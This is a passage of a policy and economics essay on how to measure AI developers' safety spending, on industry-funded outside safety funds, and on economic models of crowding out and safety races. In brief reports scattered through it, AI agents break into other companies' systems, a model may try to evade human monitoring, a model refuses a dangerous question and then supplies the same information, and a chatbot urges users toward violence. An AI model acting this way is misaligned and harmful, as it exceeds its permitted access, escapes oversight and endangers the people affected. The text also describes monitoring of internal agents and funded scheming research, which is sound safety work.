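The staffing figures are just as incomplete. OpenAI's Superalignment team had 25 people, but other OpenAI researchers also worked on safety. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, but that total does not show how many of them work on safety.

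Independent ratings mostly measure things other than spending, so they don't fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, publishes an index of company safety practices. For the winter 2025 edition, it sent companies a survey of 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, about their practices and policies for managing risk. A panel of outside experts considered the answers when grading each company, so the judgment is independent but part of the evidence comes from the companies. A company could also get a good grade for policies that cost it very little.

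Another approach is to count what companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) checked the volume of safety publications at three companies and found a declining trend for Anthropic. He says people in AI safety generally believe that Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it and Meta and xAI lower down.

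Finke rightly gives this little weight. He counts every blog post equally, whether it reports a week's work or a year's, and suggests that preprints weighted by number of authors would be a better measure. Publications are also a poor guide to the care a developer takes with its own models, because a team that spends three months finding a weakness in an unreleased system may have good reasons to publish nothing about it.

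### Engineers and delays after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic has acknowledged that its models have at times gained access to other companies' systems, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. After the incidents of 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers, just under 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees, to security, reliability and privacy work.

These engineers had been building products, so the move seems to have changed their work and not just its label. It is less clear how much of the new work counts as safety. Better security can keep a model inside its test environment or prevent theft of its weights. Reliability work mostly keeps the service running, which customers would pay for even if the models posed no danger. If most of the 150 engineers moved to reliability work, the transfer was largely an investment in the product.

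Anthropic probably did not move the engineers to meet an earmark. It had no well-known pledge to keep a given share of its staff on security, and its 6% figure describes compute use in one week and is not a commitment. A legal duty alone doesn't explain the timing very well either. Since January, SB 53 had required large developers to secure their weights and manage the risks of internal use, but the engineers stayed on product work until after the incidents.

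That makes the incidents the most likely trigger, but under Learned Hand's test an incident can also change what a duty requires. If a $2 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss that the developer reasonably considers 1% likely, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer can skip the safeguard without being negligent. After its model has broken into another company's systems, 5% might be a more reasonable estimate. The expected loss would then be $5 million, and skipping the safeguard would be negligent. Managers who respond to an incident may therefore also be responding to liability. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it another reason to show that it was dealing with the problem.

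Anthropic has also made sacrifices for safety that don't appear in its compute figures. It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Gan adds that Anthropic reports delaying releases and limiting models' initial availability so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities. Since the company also tells investors that it needs frequent releases to stay competitive, these delays may have cost it more than many research projects would.

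These are again the company's own accounts. A developer has reason to exaggerate what it gives up for safety when talking to regulators and to play it down when selling shares. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus understated both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but does not intend to slow down on its own; it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

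Measures of what Anthropic does with its systems would be more useful here than measures of its spending, and the company has begun to publish some. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because a falling rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave better or that the monitor catches less.

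Regular publication will eventually allow comparisons over time, but 2026 is an awkward baseline because the incidents, the first year of SB 53 and the share sale all overlapped. OpenAI isn't a clean comparison either, because it had its own incidents.

Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers from product teams to security work could still provide evidence about crowding out, because product teams also catch faults before a release. If those teams kept testing as thoroughly as before, the security work was an addition. If they tested less, because they had fewer people or assumed the security staff would now catch the problems, the security work replaced some of their testing. Finding out which happened would require Anthropic to release testing records from the teams that lost engineers and from similar teams that did not.

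## Outside safety funds that AI developers pay for

Safety money is easier to trace once it leaves the company, because donors and recipients usually announce it. Since 2023, developers have paid into two research funds and promised a British laboratory free use of their models, and OpenAI's charitable foundation has started making large grants. The announcements usually give the total and name the grantees, but they can't show what a developer would have spent on its own systems if it had kept the money.

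### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, started it in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund totals more than $10 million. Some of that came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not break the total down by donor, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024.

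At first, the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently of the companies. It announced the first round of grants in April 2024, for research on ways to evaluate models' capabilities and risks. Meridian approached the grantees for that round itself instead of holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund would support research only on models that companies had already deployed. Grantees therefore could not use the money to study unreleased models or models that a developer was using only internally.

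The second round was open to applicants and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the call for proposals closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over the fund. In December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5 million in total. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming.

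The Forum, the developers' own association, now manages a fund that began under an independent administrator, Meridian. Meridian was closing, so there is no reason to think the companies forced it out. But the Forum has not named the people who reviewed the second round, and it plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects", which gives whoever defines the projects more influence over what researchers study.

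The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, measure how well a model can help someone fix a failing virology experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the test as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the Forum held back pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

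The Forum's announcement does not name any developer that has run the virology test. OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, did pay SecureBio to evaluate its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026. That purchase was separate from the fund, and OpenAI might have made it even if the fund had never existed.

### British research grants and a laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs a larger research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth. The institute does not give amounts for the other companies.

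The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, which left 60 projects. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence that process and lets the institute fund more of the projects it has already vetted. If the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them.

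Some of the fund's advisers have interests of their own. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the advisory board. Yoshua Bengio, also on the board, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the first grants. Neither fact shows that anyone influenced a grant decision, and a board without people who have such ties would know much less about AI safety.

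In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The text does not describe any of the companies' share as cash.

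Credits may cost a company much less to provide than their face value. If access that sells for £100 costs £40 to provide, £100 million of credits costs £40 million. The cost is closer to the full price if the company is short of compute and has to turn paying customers away, as Anthropic may have to. Unused credits cost the company nothing. OpenAI might also have given some of its help anyway, because the help will come through Rosalind Biodefense, a program it launched in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported at the time that OpenAI was already covering access costs for selected partners.

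The lab will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. This work could limit the damage if someone used any company's model to make a pathogen, but it does not make OpenAI's or Anthropic's own models less likely to help that person.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, received a 26% stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. Observer valued the stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million, including the $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. It now plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year and has pledged $25 billion over a longer period.

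The $25 billion covers both medical research and what the foundation calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with AI. Most of it is not for making AI models safer. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience program, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. He divides the program into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, but does not give the amount for each. By comparison, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets alone.

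The model-safety part is closest to a developer's own obligations. The OpenAI Foundation wants it to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only one part of that work. This is a reasonable view of what society needs, but it means more of the money goes to preparing for harm from AI and less to preventing a particular model from causing it.

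### New York's center

New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, does similar work to the developer-funded projects but is not one of them. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, a release from the governor's office, describes a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, and another $25 million from the state university system. The release names no AI developer among the donors.

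The center will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) puts the consortium's funding at about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. EIN Presswire's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI* names Secunda, his family's foundation and the Simons Foundation, which supports scientific research, as private backers.

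More than 80 researchers will test AI systems independently for New York, but their center can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The AI Safety Fund's grantees also had limited access, despite the fund's developer money, because the fund limited them to deployed models. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on £360 million of government money, and Anthropic let the institute test its powerful Mythos model. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers can therefore decide separately whether to pay for outside research and whether to give outsiders access to their models.

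### How the sums compare with the givers' budgets

| Recipient | What developers contribute | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Part of a total of more than $10 million | Meridian at first, now the developers' association |
| Alignment Project | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus undisclosed amounts from others | The AI Security Institute and expert reviewers |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million in credits, compute, access and support | An independent nonprofit that the government is setting up |
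| OpenAI Foundation's resilience program | More than $130 million in planned grants, from a foundation that holds OpenAI shares | The foundation |
| New York's center | No known contribution | The center |

The research grants are tiny compared with the companies' revenue and spending. Microsoft and Google's parent company each had annual revenue of more than $200 billion when the AI Safety Fund started, so either could have paid the whole $10 million with about 0.005% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was in the billions, so its nonprofit's $1 million came to less than 0.1% of it. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) for the Alignment Project would cover about three hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its mid-2026 rate.

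The credits for the biosecurity lab are larger. Anthropic's maximum contribution, about $134 million, is 1.5% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and more than a third of the roughly $360 million it may have spent on safety compute in those six months, by the rough estimate in the previous section. The government has not published how long the credits will last. Spread over three years, Anthropic's maximum contribution would be about 6% of its safety compute spending, if that spending continued at the same rate.

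### Do the funds buy work that developers would not do?

OpenAI argues for outside grants on the grounds that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The Alignment Project's grants partly support this argument. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems, and a developer with a release due in three months would be unlikely to assign its own staff to that work.

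Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the grant "complements our internal alignment work". Outside and internal research probably do complement each other, but that doesn't show whether the internal budget stayed the same. OpenAI was paying outsiders for theoretical work less than two years after it closed its Superalignment team and turned away from theoretical approaches. The grant may have added research that OpenAI had no plans to do, or it may have cheaply replaced research that OpenAI used to do itself.

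It is harder to say that tests like SecureBio's add to what developers would have done themselves. A developer that sells in the European Union has to evaluate its models for systemic risks anyway, so it might have built or bought a virology test without the fund. Relying on the shared test instead is harmless as long as each developer still runs it and acts on the results.

No published study appears to have measured whether a developer did more or less safety work on its own systems after paying into an outside fund. For the research grants, any effect on budgets would be hard to detect. Even if OpenAI had cut its internal work by the full $7.5 million, the cut would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation in a large research budget. Managers might also become less careful about safety, and the small size of the grants doesn't limit that effect as it limits direct budget displacement.

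### Do developers have to use the results?

The published descriptions of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project do not require donors to use the work they fund. A company can help pay for the virology test and still be listed as a supporter if it never runs the test.

Outside work can still change what a developer does. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, which found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, a charity, funds FAR.AI and so has an interest in reporting success. If its account is right, outside research led Google to do more internal safety work rather than less. Google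 apparently acted because the finding was specific, embarrassing and about its own product, and it did not need to have paid for the research for that to happen.

The law can also turn an optional test into an expected one. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act calls for state-of-the-art evaluation, and a good public test can become part of the state of the art. Founders Pledge is now paying FAR.AI to develop manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act.

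Negligence law could have a similar effect under Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected losses it would prevent. Suppose a virology test would cost a developer $2 million to build, and running it would reduce expected losses by $1 million. The developer could skip the test without being negligent. But if an outside fund paid to build the test and running it cost only $50,000, skipping it would be negligent. An outside fund could therefore add to a developer's safety obligations, though no court has applied the formula to a frontier model in this way.

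### The independence of grantees

One division of SecureBio evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and the developer usually pays. Another division monitors wastewater and nasal swabs for signs of new outbreaks, and in 2026 it received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation. An organization that hopes for another grant of that size has a reason to evaluate OpenAI's models leniently.

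As safeguards, SecureBio gives its two divisions separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and has a public conflict-of-interest policy. The grant gives neither OpenAI nor the foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models, and the foundation reviewed the group's policies to check that they were strong enough. The safeguards have had one real test, in April 2026, when the evaluation division published serious concerns about GPT-5.5 while the grant was still undecided. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave a closely related answer that supplied the same information.

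That is good evidence against crude pressure on SecureBio, at least in this case, but weaker evidence against a gradual drift toward more favorable judgments, which the staff might not notice. People have long suspected this kind of drift in industry-paid research on gambling and tobacco. Detecting it would require comparing how evaluators with and without funding from developers judge the same models.

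The foundation is also fairly close to the company, since its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price and the two boards are almost identical. FAR.AI is a more reassuring example. It is a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, which Google helps pay for, and it has publicized a serious fault in a Google model.

The Alignment Project raises a different concern because OpenAI's money goes to a fund run by the agency that tests OpenAI's models. The money probably gives OpenAI little influence, since it is meant for outside researchers and equals less than 2% of the agency's £360 million in funding. A gift of the same size could matter much more in the United States, where the equivalent agency was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star.

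### Do the gifts soften demands on the givers?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized cybersecurity tools, training and support to organizations such as water utilities and community banks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company was under scrutiny because one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that it said could at times try to evade human monitoring. OpenAI may have timed the promise to get credit for helping, or to prepare likely targets for more AI-enabled attacks. It had said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, so in this case the promise did not replace more burdensome changes inside the company.

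Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that dangers like new biological threats need a "society-wide response" because no company can deal with them alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. He is right about outbreak detection, which no developer could provide by itself. But a developer can decide for itself whether to release a model that gives dangerous help to an amateur biologist, and a large gift to biosecurity can draw attention away from that decision.

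Governments may also grow dependent on the companies that fund safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to two thirds of the resources announced for the UK's biosecurity lab, which gives ministers a reason to avoid conflict with either company. There are also personal ties between the companies and the government. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI.

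So far there is no clear case of a government dropping a requirement because a developer paid for something else. When the UK announced the lab, its AI minister said it would be inappropriate to let "tech barons" do as they liked with the economy and society. Ministers can say that without acting on it, but the same budget included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. A government that wanted to be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to increase funding for the agency that tests their models.

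## What economic models predict

Economic models can predict what a developer would have spent on safety without a pledge, a spending floor or a fund, which company records can't show. The economist makes assumptions about what the developer wants, then works out what it would do under each rule. A small change in one of those assumptions can reverse the prediction.

### A 10 percent floor on a $10 billion budget

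Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10 billion, and a new law requires it to spend at least 10 percent, or $1 billion, on safety. If the developer would have spent $400 million anyway, the law adds $600 million. If it would have spent $1.5 billion anyway, it already complies and the law adds nothing. The law could even reduce this developer's safety spending, because managers who come to see $1 billion as the proper amount might cut the other $500 million.

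A spending requirement leads to less new safety work if developers can relabel existing work as safety. For example, a developer that spends $400 million on safety would need to add $600 million to meet a $1 billion requirement. If it reclassifies $300 million of ordinary reliability work as safety, it needs to add only $300 million.

Counting outside grants toward the spending floor mostly changes where the money goes. If the floor is $1 billion and a developer spends $400 million on its own safety work, it can comply by making $100 million in new grants and raising its own safety spending to $900 million. Total safety spending still rises by $600 million, but only $500 million of the increase goes to the developer's own systems. If the developer was already making the grants before the law, total safety spending rises by only $500 million.

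| What the developer does | Reported safety spending | Real addition, total | Real addition, own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have spent $400 million | $1 billion | $600 million | $600 million |
| Would have spent $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Would have spent $400 million, relabels $300 million | $1 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| Would have spent $400 million, makes $100 million in new grants that count | $1 billion | $600 million | $500 million |
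| Would have spent $400 million, relabels and makes the grants | $1 billion | $300 million | $200 million |

With a fixed budget, an honest $600 million comes out of capabilities research, which falls from $9.6 billion to $9 billion. A developer determined to keep that research at $9.6 billion would have to raise its whole budget. If s is safety spending and c is capabilities spending, a 10 percent floor means

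s ≥ 0.1 × (s + c), or s ≥ c/9

so the developer would need about $1.07 billion for safety. A floor that binds therefore works like an 11 percent tax on capabilities research, except that the developer spends the proceeds itself. A floor of one third, which Bengio and his co-authors asked for, would work like a 50 percent tax. The developer can avoid some of the tax by shrinking the base. Each $1 billion of research that it reclassifies as product engineering lowers its required safety spending by $100 million.

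### When one payer's money replaces another's

These calculations treat the $400 million as fixed, but a developer's own spending may depend on what others spend. Published safety research is a public good, because one developer can use a new method without leaving less of it for the others, and nobody can easily stop a rival from using it. Each developer therefore has some reason to let the others pay.

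If several people voluntarily pay for a public good, moving a modest amount of money among them does not change the total amount they provide. The economist Peter Warr proved this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalized it in 1986 in *On the private provision of public goods*. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review this neutrality result and related ones, including the result, directly relevant to levies, that contributors cut their own contributions dollar for dollar when a government taxes them to pay for the same good.

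For example, suppose two developers have $300 million each to divide between shared safety research and everything else. Each adds to research until total research spending equals the money it has left for everything else. Each therefore spends $100 million on research, which brings the total to $200 million and leaves each with $200 million. If a levy then takes $40 million from each and puts the $80 million into an outside fund for the same research, each developer cuts its own research spending to $60 million. Each still has $200 million left, and total research spending is still $200 million, so the fund has not increased it.

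The proof is short. Let G be total research, W the combined budgets of the n contributors, and hᵢ(G) the amount of money, counting both its own budget and what others spend on research, at which developer i would want exactly G. Adding up over all the contributors gives

W + (n − 1)G = h₁(G) + … + hₙ(G)

The result depends only on the combined budget W, so it doesn't matter who holds the money. A levy on the contributors reduces W by the same amount it adds to the research they all receive, and the two changes cancel.

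The theorem fails in several cases. A large enough levy increases total research, because a developer can't cut its own contribution below zero. If the levy in the example were $120 million each, both developers would stop their own research and the fund would provide $240 million, raising total research by $40 million. A levy also increases the total if it falls on a developer that was contributing nothing. If a third company like this joined the other two and each paid $40 million, the fund would collect $120 million and total research would rise by about $13 million.

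How much a fund displaces also depends on what share of it the developer pays. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* derive a formula for the case of a single contributor. For each extra dollar in the fund, the contributor's own spending falls by

(σa + b) / (a + b)

where σ is the share of that dollar that the contributor pays. The letter a stands for how quickly extra money for other purposes loses value to the contributor, and b for how quickly extra research does. If a and b are equal, each dollar displaces 50 cents when outsiders pay for the whole fund, 75 cents when the contributor pays half, and the full dollar when it pays everything.

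If a is zero, however, displacement is complete no matter who pays. A company with plenty of cash may be close to this case, since its hundredth million is worth about as much to it as its first. The case does not fit a company dividing a fixed stock of compute, because each additional chip it takes from other uses is a greater loss than the one before. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect a publicly financed fund to displace more of a rich developer's money than of its compute.

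The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that a developer cares only about the total amount of safety work. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe two exceptions, in which givers get a "warm glow" from the act of giving or benefit more from their own contributions than from anyone else's. A developer benefits more from testing its own next model than from a university's study of an older one, because the test can help it avoid legal action. Crowding out should therefore be strongest for general research that any competent group could do, and weakest for the testing and security work that the developer's own obligations require.

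Other conditions matter less or are harder to apply. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that neutrality does not hold if givers consider how their contributions change prices, as a developer might if its hiring raises researchers' salaries. Barbieri and Malueg find that when each giver has private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

Restricting a fund to a neglected topic may not avoid the problem either. Suppose one developer pays only for biosecurity research, a second only for alignment, and a third for both. As Faias and colleagues explain, the third can link the other two. If money moves from the biosecurity payer to the alignment payer, the third developer shifts its spending toward biosecurity, and both totals return to their original levels.

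### When outside research changes the value of inside work

A developer's response to outside research depends on whether that research replaces the developer's own safety work or makes it more effective. Let x be what the developer spends on testing and fixing its own model, f the outside research, and E(x, f) the developer's expected loss from harm the model causes. A developer that minimizes x + E spends until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. It therefore spends less if outside research reduces the loss that an additional dollar would prevent, and more if outside research increases it.

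The simplest case is perfect substitutes, where E depends only on the sum of x and f. If the developer would have spent $100 million by itself, $60 million of outside research reduces its spending to $40 million.

Better testing tools have a less straightforward effect on a developer's own spending. Suppose a developer expects to lose $1 billion from a model if it does no testing, and each $1 million spent on testing cuts the remaining expected loss by a fixed percentage. The table shows how much the developer would choose to spend on testing as that percentage rises.

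| Loss removed by each $1 million of testing | Developer's testing budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | $1 billion |
| 0.2% | about $347 million | $500 million |
| 1% | about $230 million | $100 million |

At 0.1 percent, the first $1 million of testing saves only $1 million, so the developer does none. If an outside fund pays for a method that is twice as good, the developer starts testing and spends $347 million. But if the fund produces a method five times better still, the developer cuts its testing budget by a third, even though its model becomes much safer.

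The same kind of outside work can raise internal spending or lower it. In this example, the remaining loss falls each time tests improve, so a regulator who watched only the budget would mistake the drop in spending after the second improvement for neglect. The result assumes that the developer acts on what the tests find and doesn't use the added safety as a reason to release more dangerous models. Economic models of racing developers drop the second assumption.

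### When a fund pays for harm

The research funds that developers pay into today do not compensate victims. A fund that did, such as a shared insurance pool or a compensation scheme that a levy pays for, would bring moral hazard, meaning that a developer takes less care because someone else bears part of the cost. Let p(x) be the probability of harm when the developer spends x on care, L the size of the loss, and c the share that the fund covers. The developer now minimizes

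x + (1 − c) × p(x) × L

and so it ignores the fund's share of the loss. Take the developer with the best tests in the table, which spends $230 million and leaves $100 million of expected loss. If a fund covers half of any harm, the developer spends only $161 million on care, and the expected harm doubles to $200 million. If the fund covers 90 percent, it spends nothing, and the expected harm is $1 billion.

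The developer takes less care because the fund charges it the same amount however careful it is. If the fund charged each developer its own expected payouts, c × p(x) × L, the developer would again bear the full cost of carelessness and would go back to spending $230 million. But the fund would need to know how careful each developer is, and outsiders lack that information. A levy on revenue or compute doesn't require it, but doesn't restore the incentive to take care either. It helps to make the developer pay part of each loss, and to let the fund recover its payments from a developer that a court finds negligent.

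For the largest harms, a fund might weaken incentives less than this example suggests, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. A developer with $20 billion in assets that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most a fifth of it. A fund that covered only the other four fifths would compensate victims without weakening the developer's incentive to take care, since the developer would never have paid that part. But because the developer's losses are limited, that incentive is already too weak, which is a reason to require care directly.

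### Rewarding the work that can be counted

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In a standard example, teachers who are paid for test scores may work harder overall, or they may neglect what the test leaves out.

For a spending floor, let t₁ be safety work that counts and t₂ be safety work that doesn't, such as following up an odd result in an unreleased model. Let b be the reward for each unit of counted work, and C(t₁, t₂) the cost of doing both. If the uncounted work earns no reward, the effect of a higher b on it is

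change in t₂ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²) per unit of b

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. The bottom of the fraction is positive at any sensible optimum, so the sign depends on C₁₂, which measures whether doing more of one task makes the other harder. If both tasks need the same people, C₁₂ is positive and rewarding the counted work reduces the uncounted work. If the tasks help each other, as when a test needed for the regulator's report also reveals a fault, C₁₂ is negative and both increase.

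Suppose managers divide a safety team of 100 people evenly between work that a rule would count and work that it wouldn't, because they value both equally and each has diminishing returns (its value is the square root of the number of people on it). If the rule doubled the value of counted work, managers would put 80 people on it and leave 20 on the rest. The company's reported safety work would rise by 60 percent, although the team would be the same size. The team would have to grow to 250 people before 50 of them were again doing uncounted work.

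This distortion should be largest for a developer that struggles to meet the spending floor, because a company already well above it gains nothing by counting more spending as safety. Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the measured task or giving the two tasks to different people. For AI developers, this could mean a low floor, or keeping the staff who decide on releases separate from those responsible for meeting the floor.

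### Cheaper safety in a race

The models described above leave out competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an early model of an AI race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016. In this model, firms differ in how fast they could develop a transformative AI system if they took no precautions. Each firm then chooses how careful to be. Precautions lower a firm's score, and the firm with the highest score wins. Cutting safety therefore raises a firm's chance of winning, and when one firm cuts safety, the others have more reason to do the same.

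Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the purchase of compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the compute is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with more of it. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize for all of them.

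The exponent θ matters most, because it measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, making a system more capable doesn't make it more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be negative for a product like a self-driving car, which people are unlikely to buy unless it is safe.

In the model, a change in the price of compute can raise or lower a developer's chance of avoiding disaster. If the developer multiplies both kinds of compute by m, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of m^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at four to one, an 80 percent chance. If θ is 2, quadrupling both kinds of compute halves the odds to two to one, or 67 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same increase raises the chance to 85 percent.

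Developers can also change how they divide the compute, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its own choices. For identical developers, they found that cheaper compute makes disaster more likely exactly when θ > α/β, a pattern that held across the many cases they checked by computer but that they did not prove. A levy on compute would raise its price, so even before anyone spent the proceeds, it would make developers safer when θ > α/β and less safe otherwise.

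An outside fund that paid for a better safety technique would make safety cheaper, which means a higher A in these equations. Jensen and colleagues did not study that change, but their equations can be used to calculate its effect. Suppose two identical developers, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, lose only the prize if there is a disaster. If each starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, the risk that at least one of them causes a disaster is 19 percent.

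A technique that doubled A would cut this risk to about 10 percent if neither developer changed anything else. But both would respond by putting about 25 percent more compute into performance and about 22 percent less into safety. The risk would then settle at about 14 percent, which would cancel a little under half of the possible reduction. Neither developer would gain an advantage, because each would still win half the time.

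In this example, the fund makes the world safer while each developer does less safety work of its own. The developers' response is called risk compensation, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) offers a tool for exploring it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that risk compensation can be worrisome even without competition, but that competition often makes it worse. How much to expect in practice is unknown. A comment on the post *Notes on risk compensation* stresses that the post aims to lay out the logic, not to argue that it applies in any particular field.

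Subsidizing only the careful developers also has problems. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A moderate subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often increases the risk, because the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. The result for very large subsidies assumes that the winner's prize is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the subsidized developer may keep pushing for it even when no rival can compete.

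Two newer models suggest that paying for safety research may not be enough to stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at each moment how fast to advance. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Faster safety research makes any given speed less dangerous, but racing at full speed remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. This result assumes safety research moves at a steady pace the firms don't control, which fits an outside fund better than a developer's own safety team.

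*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on compute, divides the pressure to race into impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster does to others, and competition for the prize. Requiring every developer to spend a minimum amount on safety would mainly reduce the pressure from competition. Impatience and disregard for others could still lead developers to spend too little on safety, even if they didn't fear being overtaken.

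### Where the safety compute comes from

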